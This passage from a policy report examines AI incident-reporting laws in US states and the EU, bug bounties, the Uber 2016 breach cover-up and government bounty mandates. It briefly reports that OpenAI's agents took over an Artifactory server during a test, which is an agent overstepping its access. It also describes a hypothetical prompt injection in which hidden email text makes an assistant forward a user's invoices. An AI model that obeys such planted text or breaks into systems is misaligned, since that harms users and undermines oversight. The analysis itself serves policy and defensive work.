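None of these laws provides for warning other developers. A public announcement by OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own records in July. The states could fix this without publishing sensitive details by promptly sending developers a technical warning that doesn't name the company involved. Transparency advocates also reasonably complain about the yearly summaries, because so few companies train frontier models that officials may have to remove most of the useful information to keep the companies anonymous.

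The third common objection is that a company operating nationally will have to follow several different laws. At present, the three states' laws overlap more than they conflict. They share a definition of a critical safety incident and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, and a developer that files everywhere within 72 hours will meet all the other incident deadlines. As Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, Illinois can also accept compliance with federal rules that are at least as strict as its own. California and New York have similar provisions, although developers would still have to send New York a copy of each incident report. Illinois will accept federal rules only if they also require comparable audits.

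The objection will become stronger if more states pass laws with different definitions. A single federal standard would solve that problem, but Congress could also use it to replace strong rules with weak ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which still considered the bill unusually promising. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would also override state AI laws.

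Bullock (2026) argued in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework proposed so far, but harmful on balance because it overrode state laws so broadly. In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute similarly asked for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed. The coalition also argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding standards, since companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

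A federal minimum would leave companies with some duplicate paperwork, but a shared form could remove most of it. A federal law that abolished the state duties and then proved too weak would be harder to recover from, because the states could no longer make up for its weaknesses.

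## European Union duties to report incidents and vulnerabilities

European Union law covers some events that the American state laws leave out, such as break-ins that injure nobody. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires companies that sell software and connected devices to tell national cybersecurity teams when attackers exploit a flaw in their products. From December 2027, it will also require those companies to have a policy for receiving reports of flaws from outsiders. Neither law requires anyone to pay for a report.

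### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act contains the duty to report incidents, which began on August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as a risk that comes from the most powerful models and could significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

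The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, and the act sets no minimum revenue. The European Commission can add other models based on their capabilities or number of users. The rules apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

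A provider must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and sometimes to national authorities. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

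A single death is enough to require a report in the European Union. If a poisoner used Dana's jailbreak to kill ten people, the developer would have to report the incident there, though perhaps not in California. The developer would not have to report the jailbreak alone in either place.

### Deadlines and evaluators in the Code of Practice

The phrase "without undue delay" is very open to interpretation. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets fixed deadlines instead. These start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident.

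| What the model was involved in | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. They have twice as long to send the initial report for a death as for a hacked server, perhaps because it can take longer to work out whether a chatbot contributed.

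By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these deadlines. Meta refused to sign. Signing makes it easier to demonstrate compliance because, as Mishcon de Reya notes, providers may rely on a code of practice to do so. Meta still has to report serious incidents, but it has more freedom to argue about how much delay is undue.

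Signatories to the Code also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, unless it is about as safe as a model they have already assessed or they cannot find anyone suitable. After release, they give some evaluators free access for further research and promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, these evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

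Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company generally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It can ask for a longer delay if publishing them would materially increase a systemic risk.

These terms come close to the two safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, since closing someone's account would be a form of technical retaliation. Thirty business days, or about six weeks, is shorter than the 90 days they suggested. The main weakness is that the promise protects only evaluators, and Dana, who tests chatbots from her own account, might not count as one. Anthropic has signed the Code, but the non-disclosure agreement would still bind her if she joined Anthropic's bug bounty.

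Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

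The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, until December 2027 or August 2028. The delay does not apply to Article 55 or to the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

### What makers of digital products must report

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to any software or hardware that connects to a device or network, from smart door locks to accounting programs. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without the owner's permission. An example of a severe incident is an attacker inserting malicious code into a product's updates.

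| Stage | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The early warning can be very short. For an exploited flaw, the main thing it must include is a list of the EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available. The 72-hour notification describes the general nature of the flaw and the attack, what the manufacturer has done about them and what users can do. The final report adds the severity, the impact, details of the fix and anything the manufacturer knows about the attacker.

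The manufacturer submits each notice once, through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The notice normally goes at the same time to ENISA and to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. A company with no main establishment in the EU reports to the CSIRT in the country of its authorized representative or, failing that, of its importer, its distributor or most of its users. The CSIRT then passes the notice to its counterparts wherever the product is available, and gives the authorities that enforce the act the information they need.

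The manufacturer must also inform affected users of the vulnerability or incident and, if necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer takes too long, the CSIRT can inform them instead. After consulting the manufacturer about a severe incident, the CSIRT can also inform the public or require the manufacturer to do so.

ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) adds that organizations supporting open-source software must also report, to the extent that they help develop it. They do not face fines, but a manufacturer that breaks the reporting rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Under the act, merely reporting a flaw does not increase a company's liability, but the flaw itself can still lead to a lawsuit.

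Most disputes are likely to be about when a company became aware of a problem. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that Commission guidance from July 2026 ties the meaning of "aware" to existing European rules on data breaches. A company is aware once an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide to the act. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer complaint or a news story can start the reporting period, as can the company's own discovery. A company probably has time to check whether a complaint is true, but it would be in a weak position if it left the complaint unread for a week.

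Addleshaw Goddard also notes that manufacturers must report the exploited flaws they learn about, even in products they no longer support, but do not have to search their old products for them. As with the AI Act, a company that doesn't look for attacks therefore has less to report.

The requirement for a malicious actor is also hard to apply to AI agents. In July, OpenAI's agents took over the company's copy of Artifactory during a test, and OpenAI reported a flaw in the software to its maker, JFrog. If this had happened after September 11, it would have been unclear whether an agent trying to pass a test was a "malicious actor", and therefore whether JFrog had to report an exploited flaw. The definition of a severe incident might cover some of these cases, because it does not require malice. For example, it could cover an agent's break-in to a developer's update system that put the developer's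 customers at risk.

### Disclosure policies and the wording on bounties

The rest of the manufacturers' duties apply from December 11, 2027. An annex requires each manufacturer to "put in place and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure" and to provide a contact address for reports. Users must be able to reach the company through something other than automated tools, so an AI company could not rely on a chatbot alone to receive bug reports. Manufacturers must also fix flaws without delay, normally provide security updates for free, and publish information about each flaw once an update is available. In justified cases, they can postpone publication until users have had a chance to install it.

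More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined had no way for outsiders to report a flaw. Any of them that sells software covered by the act will have to create one. The word "enforce" may also matter, because a company that publishes a policy and then ignores reports would risk a fine.

The duties still give finders fewer assurances than CISA gives people who report flaws in US federal systems. Neither the article on manufacturers' duties nor the annex sets a deadline for replying to finders or bans lawsuits against them. The act's introductory text describes a process that lets the manufacturer fix a flaw before anyone publishes the details, but doesn't limit how long the process can take. It also encourages, but doesn't require, EU countries to protect researchers from prosecution and civil liability, as Portugal has partly done.

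Recital 76, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the act's purpose, discusses bug bounties. It notes that details of exploitable flaws can sell for high prices on the black market, and says manufacturers "should be able to use programmes" that give finders recognition and compensation. This wording permits bounties but doesn't require them. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties on their own, and neither the article on manufacturers' duties nor the annex mentions payment.

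A company can therefore comply with a policy that offers no payment. If it offers a bounty, it decides how much to pay and for which flaws. Those limits don't remove its other duties, so a manufacturer that refuses to pay for a report of a serious security flaw would still have to fix the flaw.

### Models, apps and websites

The AI Act's duty to report incidents is tied to the model, so it applies whether people use the model on a website, in an app or through another company's product. The Cyber Resilience Act instead covers products, and its application depends heavily on whether customers run any part of the product themselves.

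Orrick explains that the act normally covers software only if the user downloads, installs or otherwise receives it, so software that runs remotely is usually outside its scope. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), an academic paper on the act, describes cloud computing as excluded and notes that NIS2, a separate cybersecurity directive, applies instead. However, a remote service counts as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer developed the service or had someone develop it. The European Union gives the example of a mobile app that needs access to its maker's database.

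| How people get the AI | AI Act incident duty | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a website only | On the model's developer, if the model has systemic risk | Usually does not apply |
| Installed app from the model's own developer | On the developer, if the model has systemic risk | Covers the app and the servers it needs |
| Installed app that uses another company's model | On the model's developer, not the app's maker | Covers the app, but usually not the rented model |
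| Model that customers download | On the developer, if the model has systemic risk | Probably applies if the developer sells it, but not if it gives the model away without making money from it |

The Cyber Resilience Act may therefore cover a chatbot's phone app but not the same chatbot in a browser. A company that offers both will probably run one reporting process for them, so the gap matters more for companies that only have a website. NIS2 requires medium-sized and large cloud providers to report significant incidents, but a smaller firm may have no comparable duty.

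It is also unclear how many AI flaws count as vulnerabilities. The act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a "cyber threat" can exploit. A prompt injection that leaks someone's email clearly qualifies, but Dana's jailbreak probably does not, because it doesn't compromise anyone's computer or data. The act does tell makers of high-risk AI systems to consider AI-specific attacks, such as planting bad data in a model's training material, so it was written with more than conventional bugs in mind. Orrick reports that the Commission may later publish guidance on how the act and the AI Act fit together.

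### A flaw in an email assistant

Suppose a company in Dublin sells an AI assistant that customers install on their laptops to sort their email. The company rents the underlying model, which has systemic risk, from an American developer. Marek, a security researcher, finds that hidden text in an email can make the assistant forward the user's recent invoices to the sender.

If Marek finds the flaw in December 2026 and nobody has used it in an attack, the company does not have to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the act's introductory text exempts flaws found through good-faith testing. The company doesn't need a disclosure policy yet either. The American developer has nothing to report under the AI Act, because the flaw has caused no harm.

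Marek, like anyone else, may voluntarily report a flaw in a covered product to a CSIRT or ENISA, which must protect the information he provides. Dana has no such option in the United States. The CSIRT can deal with compulsory reports first, so Marek may have to wait.

If Marek finds the same flaw in 2028, the company must have a contact address and a disclosure policy and must fix the flaw without delay, though he will still have no right to be paid. Products already on the market before December 11, 2027 are exempt from these duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. AI products change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long. The act also requires manufacturers to report flaws in components to whoever makes them, so if the flaw is in the model, the company might have to tell the American developer. It is doubtful, however, whether a model that runs on someone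 else's servers is a component.

Suppose criminals discover the flaw in December 2026. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, a customer complains that a stranger has her invoices. By 3 p.m., staff have found the malicious email and are reasonably certain what happened. The company must send its early warning to the Irish CSIRT and ENISA by 3 p.m. on Tuesday, and the fuller notification by 3 p.m. on Thursday. It must also warn the affected customers. The Irish CSIRT informs its counterparts in other countries where the assistant is sold.

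On Friday, the company releases a filter that removes hidden text from emails before the assistant reads them. The company then has 14 days to send the final report. A measure that reduces the danger is enough to start this deadline, even if it isn't a complete fix. Without such a measure, the final report might never fall due, although the CSIRT could still ask for an interim one.

The American developer probably has nothing to report, since stolen invoices are unlikely to amount to a serious incident. That would change if attackers used the flaw to delete a hospital's emails about urgent test results and a patient died. If the developer has signed the Code, it would have ten days to report after learning that its model was involved. The Dublin company has no duty under Article 55, so the developer might first hear about the death from a journalist. Signatories do promise to make it easier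 for business customers and users to report serious incidents to them.

If the Dublin company offered the assistant only through a website, the Cyber Resilience Act would usually not apply, even if the customer lost the same invoices. She might still hear about the theft because of Europe's data protection law, which has its own 72-hour deadline for reporting personal data breaches to a regulator.

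### The first three months of reporting

The reporting platform opened on time. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) announced on September 11 that the reporting duty had begun, more than a year before the technical rules for products take effect. Three days later, Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the platform was live.

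At launch, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, the form for reporting an exploited flaw had no field for when the manufacturer became aware of it, and ENISA had left this for a later release. The form for severe incidents asked when the company detected the incident, which may be earlier than when it became reasonably certain of it. Officials could not tell from the forms alone whether a company had met the 24-hour deadline. Companies therefore need to keep their own records of who knew what and when, though careless ones may not.

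No public count yet exists of the reports ENISA has received or of how many concern AI products. ENISA must report on trends every two years, but the first report is not due until September 2028, and it goes to a group of national officials. The Commission must assess the platform by the same month. Monthly totals would be easy to publish sooner. They would show whether companies were reporting at all, and they would not help attackers.

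### Is a central store of unfixed flaws too dangerous?

Many of the flaws on the platform will not have fixes when manufacturers report them. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the platform "an extraordinary target". A spy agency or criminal group that broke into it could learn about attacks on products across Europe. Sharing each notice with many national teams also gives intruders more places to steal it from, and a government might be tempted to use the flaws itself.

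The act limits this risk because it requires manufacturers to report a flaw only if someone is already exploiting it, so at least one attacker already knows about it. China's rule is riskier in this respect because it also makes companies report flaws that nobody has exploited. In the first 72 hours, the European notices need only general information, which is much less useful to a thief than working attack code. ENISA must also make sure that officials share information about unfixed flaws only with people who need it.

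A CSIRT can also delay passing a notice to other countries. Under the introductory text, this would be justified, for example, when a coordinated disclosure is already under way, or when a fix is due shortly and immediate sharing would do more harm than good. A regulation that the Commission adopted in December 2025 sets out the conditions for delay but never requires it (copy published by Springlex, 2026). In rarer cases, such as when further sharing would create an imminent high risk, even ENISA receives only an outline at first.

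This is a fairly good answer for the compulsory reports. A flaw that one criminal group has used against a few victims could do far more damage if thousands of attackers learned about it, but that could also happen if the manufacturer kept quiet and other groups found the flaw themselves. The answer is weaker for voluntary reports like Marek's, which go through the same platform but may describe flaws that no attacker knows about. A CSIRT could reduce that danger by keeping the technical details off the platform until a fix is ready.

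Delaying a notice also carries risks. If the Irish CSIRT held back the notice about the email assistant for a week, its German counterpart could not warn German companies using the assistant. The manufacturer would still have to tell affected customers, but some might not read the message, and the manufacturer has more reason than a CSIRT to play down the danger.

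## Uber's 2016 payment to hackers and the limits of a bounty contract

A company that is legally required to report an incident may be able to use its bug bounty to pay the finder to keep quiet. In 2016, two hackers copied data on about 57 million people from Uber, the ride-hailing company. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. Uber did not tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about the breach, even though the FTC was already investigating the company's security. A jury later convicted Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, of two federal crimes.

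### From data theft to bug bounty

The FTC was investigating an earlier breach, from 2014. A hacker had found an access key in code that an Uber engineer posted publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, and had used it to download personal data from Uber's cloud storage. In May 2015, the FTC sent Uber a written demand that covered any other unauthorized access to users' personal information, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor whom Uber had hired the month before, supervised the company's answers. On November 4, 2016, he testified to the FTC under oath about how Uber protected its data.

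Ten days later, the hackers emailed him. They had found another access key on GitHub, this time in Uber's private code. According to the FTC, the hackers said they got in with passwords exposed in other companies' breaches. The FTC also reports that Uber had not stopped its engineers from reusing passwords or required a second form of identification. The hackers took 25.6 million names and email addresses and 607,000 names with driver's license numbers from American riders and drivers alone. They demanded a six-figure payment.

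The *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes how the theft became a bounty award. Craig Clark, a lawyer who reported to Sullivan, testified that Sullivan asked him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" Clark came up with a theory that Uber could avoid its disclosure requirements by treating the hackers as employees or agents. Uber paid the hackers $100,000, ten times its usual maximum bounty.

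In return, the hackers promised that they had not taken or stored any data. Clark testified that he told Sullivan this wording was wrong, and that Sullivan replied it would stay. The hackers also promised not to tell anyone about the flaws or their dealings with Uber without its written permission. Uber promised not to seek civil or criminal remedies against them. At first they signed under pseudonyms, but Uber worked out who they were in January 2017 and had them sign again in their real names.

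Sullivan told Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreement but did not tell the company's general counsel. In August 2017 the FTC, still unaware of the second breach, announced a proposed settlement with Uber over the first. Sullivan told Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Kalanick that fall, about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public, a year after Uber had discovered it.

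### The charges against Sullivan

Prosecutors charged Sullivan in 2020 with obstructing the FTC's investigation, which carried a maximum sentence of five years, and with misprision of a felony, which carried a maximum of three. Misprision means concealing a felony that someone else has committed, and prosecutors must prove that the defendant did something to hide the crime beyond staying silent. The trial judge found evidence of this in the payment and in the non-disclosure agreement, which was meant to recast the theft as a bounty award.

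The jury convicted Sullivan on both counts in October 2022. Arnold & Porter's *Ex-Uber CSO Joseph Sullivan Sentenced to Probation* (2023) reports that prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine because the case was the first of its kind. The judge warned that future offenders should expect time in custody. Security professionals disagreed about the case, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023).

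Sullivan's best defense was that a lawyer had approved the plan. Clark testified that he had advised the team it could properly treat the incident as an authorized bounty if it secured the data, made sure the hackers had not spread it and obtained a non-disclosure agreement. Clark believed the team had met those conditions. But Sullivan had prosecuted computer crime, and a year after the breach he still called the intruders "unauthorized" in an email to Khosrowshahi. The false promise about the data also undermines the defense, because an honest attempt to authorize the hackers' conduct would have described what they did.

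Prosecutors did not charge Uber. In a non-prosecution agreement, the company admitted that its staff had failed to report the breach to the FTC (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach*). Prosecutors gave Uber credit for its new managers' disclosure of the breach and for its help with the case against Sullivan. Uber had already paid $148 million to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

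### Could a later agreement authorize the break-in?

Sullivan appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal courts in California and eight other western states. He argued that Uber's agreement had retroactively authorized the hackers' access, so there was no felony for him to conceal and he was not guilty of misprision. In *USA v. Sullivan*, McKeown (2025) rejected this argument for a three-judge panel, which upheld both convictions.

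The hackers' crime was accessing computers "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. McKeown reasoned that this phrase modifies the present-tense verb "accesses", so a court must ask whether someone had permission at the moment of access. The court's earlier decisions had read the law the same way. The hackers had used stolen credentials to enter private servers, and nobody argued that they had permission beforehand. Their crime was therefore complete before Uber wrote the nondisclosure agreement, which could not make the access lawful afterward.

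The court also considered what would happen if companies could grant or withdraw permission retroactively. A company could withdraw permission the day after a good-faith researcher tested its systems, which might turn her lawful research into a crime. Hackers could steal data, demand a ransom and insist that the company rewrite its bounty terms to excuse them. The risk of losing permission retroactively matters especially to AI researchers, who already depend on companies to judge whether they acted in good faith. Under the court's reading, a developer that authorizes a test cannot make it criminal later by changing its terms.

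The court did not decide whether a bounty program can authorize access in advance, because Uber's program had not authorized these hackers' access. This leaves some legal uncertainty for ordinary participants, though nothing in the reasoning suggests that prior permission would give them no protection.

Sullivan also argued that the jury should have been required to find that he personally had a duty to give the FTC the information. The court did not decide this, because any mistake in the jury instructions was harmless. Both sides accepted that Uber had such a duty, and a person who willfully causes a company to break its duty can be guilty without having one himself. Sullivan then asked the Supreme Court to consider whether jurors needed a separate instruction about the link between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 29, 2026 (U.S.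 Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026).

### What the contract could not change

A company can decide which flaws its bounty covers and how much it pays, ask finders to keep quiet, and give up its own right to sue them. But its contract with a finder cannot remove a statutory duty it owes to someone else, such as a duty to tell a regulator or the people whose data it lost.

The Ninth Circuit did not state that rule in those terms, because nobody disputed Uber's duty to the FTC. But its decision on authorization defeats the most obvious way around the rule. Clark's theory was that there would be no breach to disclose if Uber treated the hackers as its own agents. A later agreement cannot change whether the access was authorized when it happened, so it is hard to see how such an agreement could erase the breach. *FTC Stregnthens Penalties Against Uber for Covering Up Data Breach* (2018) recounts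 that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, had told Congress in 2018 that a bug bounty does not excuse a company from breach notification laws.

Dutch law required Uber to report the same breach within 72 hours, and the Dutch regulator fined Uber's American parent and Dutch subsidiary €600,000 for failing to notify the regulator and the people affected. Debevoise's *Uber Fined over $1.1Million by EU Data Protection Authorities* (2018) explains that the regulator counted from November 2016, when the parent learned of the breach, although the subsidiary did not hear about it for almost a year. An internal Uber contract made the subsidiary alone responsible for the data, but AKD's *The Dutch Data Protection Authority has imposed a penalty on Uber* (2019) reports that the regulator did not consider such contracts decisive and looked at which company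 made the decisions.

Uber's silence about the breach broke the law in the Netherlands but not in Britain, although the payment and the agreements were the same. The breach affected 2.7 million customers in Britain, more than 15 times as many people as in the Netherlands, but the ICO, the British data protection regulator, acknowledged that the law at the time imposed no duty to report data breaches. It fined Uber £385,000 for poor security and could only criticize the company for paying the hackers and keeping quiet.

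The agreement did not protect the hackers from prosecution either, because Uber could promise not to pursue them itself but could not bind the government. Both pleaded guilty in October 2019 to conspiring to commit computer fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office says the pair broke into the online training site Lynda.com after Sullivan helped cover up the Uber hack. An early report from Uber might have led the police to them sooner and prevented that break-in.

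After learning about the breach, the FTC withdrew its settlement and negotiated a stricter one. FTC (2018) announced that Uber would have to keep certain records of bounty reports about flaws that had exposed or could expose consumers' data. Uber's privacy program also had to address how it handled outsiders' reports, and Uber could face civil penalties if it failed to tell the FTC about certain future incidents. These requirements addressed the secrecy, but the FTC did not announce any minimum payment or required scope for the bounty, leaving those terms to Uber.

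### Telling a bounty from a ransom

The FTC and the ICO both distinguished Uber's payment from a legitimate bounty because the hackers had exploited the flaw to steal data instead of only reporting it. The difference was clear in this case but may be harder to see in others. Ian Birdsey, a lawyer quoted in Out-Law's *Uber fined in the UK and Netherlands over data breach*, pointed out that someone reporting a flaw may mention a particular file or database and may hint that a reward would be welcome.

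A finder may need to open one record to prove that a flaw is real, but not to download 57 million. Demanding money to delete data is much closer to extortion than to research. These signs should help a company decide whether to pay, but they don't determine whether it must report, because a polite finder who copies thousands of customers' records without permission may still have caused a breach.

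Suppose Marek tests the Dublin company's email assistant by sending hidden instructions to his own account, and it forwards his own invoices. The company can pay him and ask him to wait for a fix. If he instead collects invoices from 3,000 strangers, the company must consider its duties under data protection law, even if he deletes the files, accepts a bounty and signs a non-disclosure agreement.

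### A jailbreak that nobody is known to have misused

Dana's universal jailbreak is different because she has not taken anyone's data and nobody is known to have used it to cause harm. Neither the American state laws nor the EU's AI Act therefore requires the developer to report it. If she joins a bounty program and signs its non-disclosure agreement, the company can pay her and tell nobody without breaking those laws' reporting rules. The Uber case doesn't make that agreement unlawful.

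| What the company learns | Is there a duty to report? | What a bounty contract can do |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder has copied customers' personal data | Usually, under breach notification laws | Pay the finder, but not excuse the company from reporting |
| A jailbreak exists, with no known misuse | Not under the AI incident laws in California, New York, Illinois or the EU | Keep the finding private |
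| Someone has used the jailbreak to kill one person | Yes in the EU if the model has systemic risk, but perhaps not in the three states | Leave any existing duty unchanged |
| A federal agency demands all known jailbreaks during an investigation | Yes, if the demand is valid | Give the company no excuse for hiding the report |

Dana's finding is closer to the access key in Uber's code than to the theft. The key was a flaw, but Uber lost no data until somebody used it. The comparison is imperfect because Uber could cancel the key once it knew about it, and the key opened no other company's storage, while a jailbreak may still work after a fix and may also work on rival models.

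Data breach laws also set a lower threshold for reporting than most AI incident laws. Uber had assurances that the hackers had destroyed the data, but Dutch law still required it to report that they had taken it. Breach notification laws treat losing control of personal data as serious in itself, partly because people may need to protect themselves from fraud before it happens. Most AI incident duties begin only after an injury or some other serious harm. A legislature could bring AI law closer to data protection law by requiring developers to report any confirmed universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

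A report under such a law would have to differ from the notices that companies send after data breaches. Uber could tell drivers that hackers had their license numbers, but no developer could list the people a biology jailbreak might endanger, and those people could do little with a warning. A regulator and the developers of other vulnerable models could do more, but they would need technical details that would be dangerous to publish, so the report would have to be confidential at first.

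It is also harder to rule out misuse of a jailbreak than to confirm what hackers have taken, which Uber's staff did quickly. A harmful conversation may look like any other until someone searches for it, so a company that reports "no known misuse" may simply not have looked very hard, as Anthropic had not before July 2026.

The last row of the table comes closest to what happened at Uber. Sullivan's obstruction conviction depended on the FTC's open investigation, in which the agency had asked about other breaches. If a federal agency investigating an AI developer similarly demanded information about known jailbreaks, the developer could not lawfully use Dana's non-disclosure agreement to justify concealing her report. An employee who deliberately hid it could face the same charge as Sullivan, even though no AI statute had required the company to report the jailbreak before the agency asked.

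## Laws that require or set the price of a reward

No law required Uber to offer a bounty or specified the amount, but a few laws do require rewards. Switzerland's rules on electronic voting require payment for useful reports of security flaws, and Congress has ordered two US departments to create bounties for systems they use. These laws leave the amounts to whoever runs the program. American securities law comes closest to setting a price, because it entitles whistleblowers to 10% to 30% of large penalties. But those awards are for evidence of lawbreaking, and a company does not break the law merely because its model has a flaw.

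### Switzerland's voting system

The 26 Swiss cantons run their own elections, and some let citizens vote online on a trial basis. The Federal Chancellery (2022), the Swiss government's staff office, sets conditions for these trials in its Ordinance on Electronic Voting. Under Article 13, a canton must name a body to which anyone can report flaws, including those found by trying to break into the system during a public test. That body must assess each report, tell the finder what it concluded and what it will do, and publish this information. The canton must also ensure that finders receive a "suitable financial reward" for security reports that help improve the system.

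The article gives no amounts. The version in French, one of the country's official languages, requires cantons to have finders paid fairly ("de manière équitable"). A finder might use that wording to argue that a payment was too low, but the article does not explain how to judge fairness or where to appeal. The Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems* adds that cantons are to offer a permanent bounty under Article 13.

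Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, developed the system and runs the bounty. Under its terms in March 2026, Swiss Post offered rewards from €100 to €230,000:

| What the finder can do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Change votes or the result without voters or the system noticing | €70,000 to €230,000 |
| Change votes without the voter noticing, although the system does | €50,000 to €70,000 |
| Learn from the server how someone voted | €40,000 to €50,000 |
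| Store a vote that nobody can decrypt, or that gives a voter an unfair advantage | €30,000 to €40,000 |
| Exploit another critical flaw in the code, protocol or specification | Up to €50,000 |

The top prize is more than four times what OpenAI offers for a universal biology jailbreak, but nobody appears to have won it. The largest reward that Swiss Post listed was €40,000, and the average was about €2,087. Between starting the wider program in early 2021 and June 2024, Swiss Post paid €193,950 and received 344 reports. It rated five of the reports high in severity and none critical.

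Payments vary widely from year to year. Swiss Post's *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* (2025) records a single payment of €500. According to Dauner's *Hacker test passed* (2026), Swiss Post confirmed six of 85 reports in the July 2026 test and paid about 38,000 francs. The most serious finding could have made the voting server unavailable but did not threaten the votes. The 2026 test drew traffic from about twice as many internet addresses, and Swiss Post gave 20 selected testers extra ways to examine the system, which may explain some of the increase.

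Swiss Post sets most of the scope, but the government has some influence through the ordinance. To earn a special reward, an attack has to work under the ordinance's assumptions about which parts of the system people can trust. For example, the system has four control components that check one another, and an attack that works only if all four are compromised does not qualify. Swiss Post also excludes phishing, physical attacks and attempts to overload the servers.

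Swiss Post's own analysts judge the reports together with the bounty platform YesWeHack. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) shows that they rejected 84 of the 103 reports received since the end of June, because they could not reproduce them or saw no vulnerability. So a Swiss finder depends on the supplier's judgement, much as Dana would at Anthropic. But the finder can test the system on her own computer, because Swiss Post publishes its source code. Swiss Post also publishes every finding it accepts and treats testing within its rules as authorized access under Swiss criminal law.

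Swiss Post already set the reward amounts before the 2022 ordinance. The Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* explains that the company decided how much to pay finders in that test, while the federal government and the cantons contributed 250,000 francs towards the test's cost. The ordinance guarantees a reward for useful reports, but Swiss Post still chooses the amount.

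### The Pentagon's AI bounty

Congress gave the US Defense Department a weaker instruction. Section 1542 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, which became law on December 22, 2023, required the department's chief digital and AI officer to develop a bounty for general-purpose generative models that the department was integrating into its work. The officer had to develop it within 180 days, by June 19, 2024, if money was available. AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023) reproduces the section in full. It says the officer "may carry out" the program after developing it, so the department could comply by designing a bounty without ever opening it.

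Congress also weakened the requirement for contractors. The 2023 Senate bill, which BillSponsor reproduces, required every Defense Department contract to allow participation in the bounty. The final text adds "as may be appropriate" to this requirement. The change could matter a lot for AI, because the department may be unable to invite outsiders to attack a company's model if their contract forbids it.

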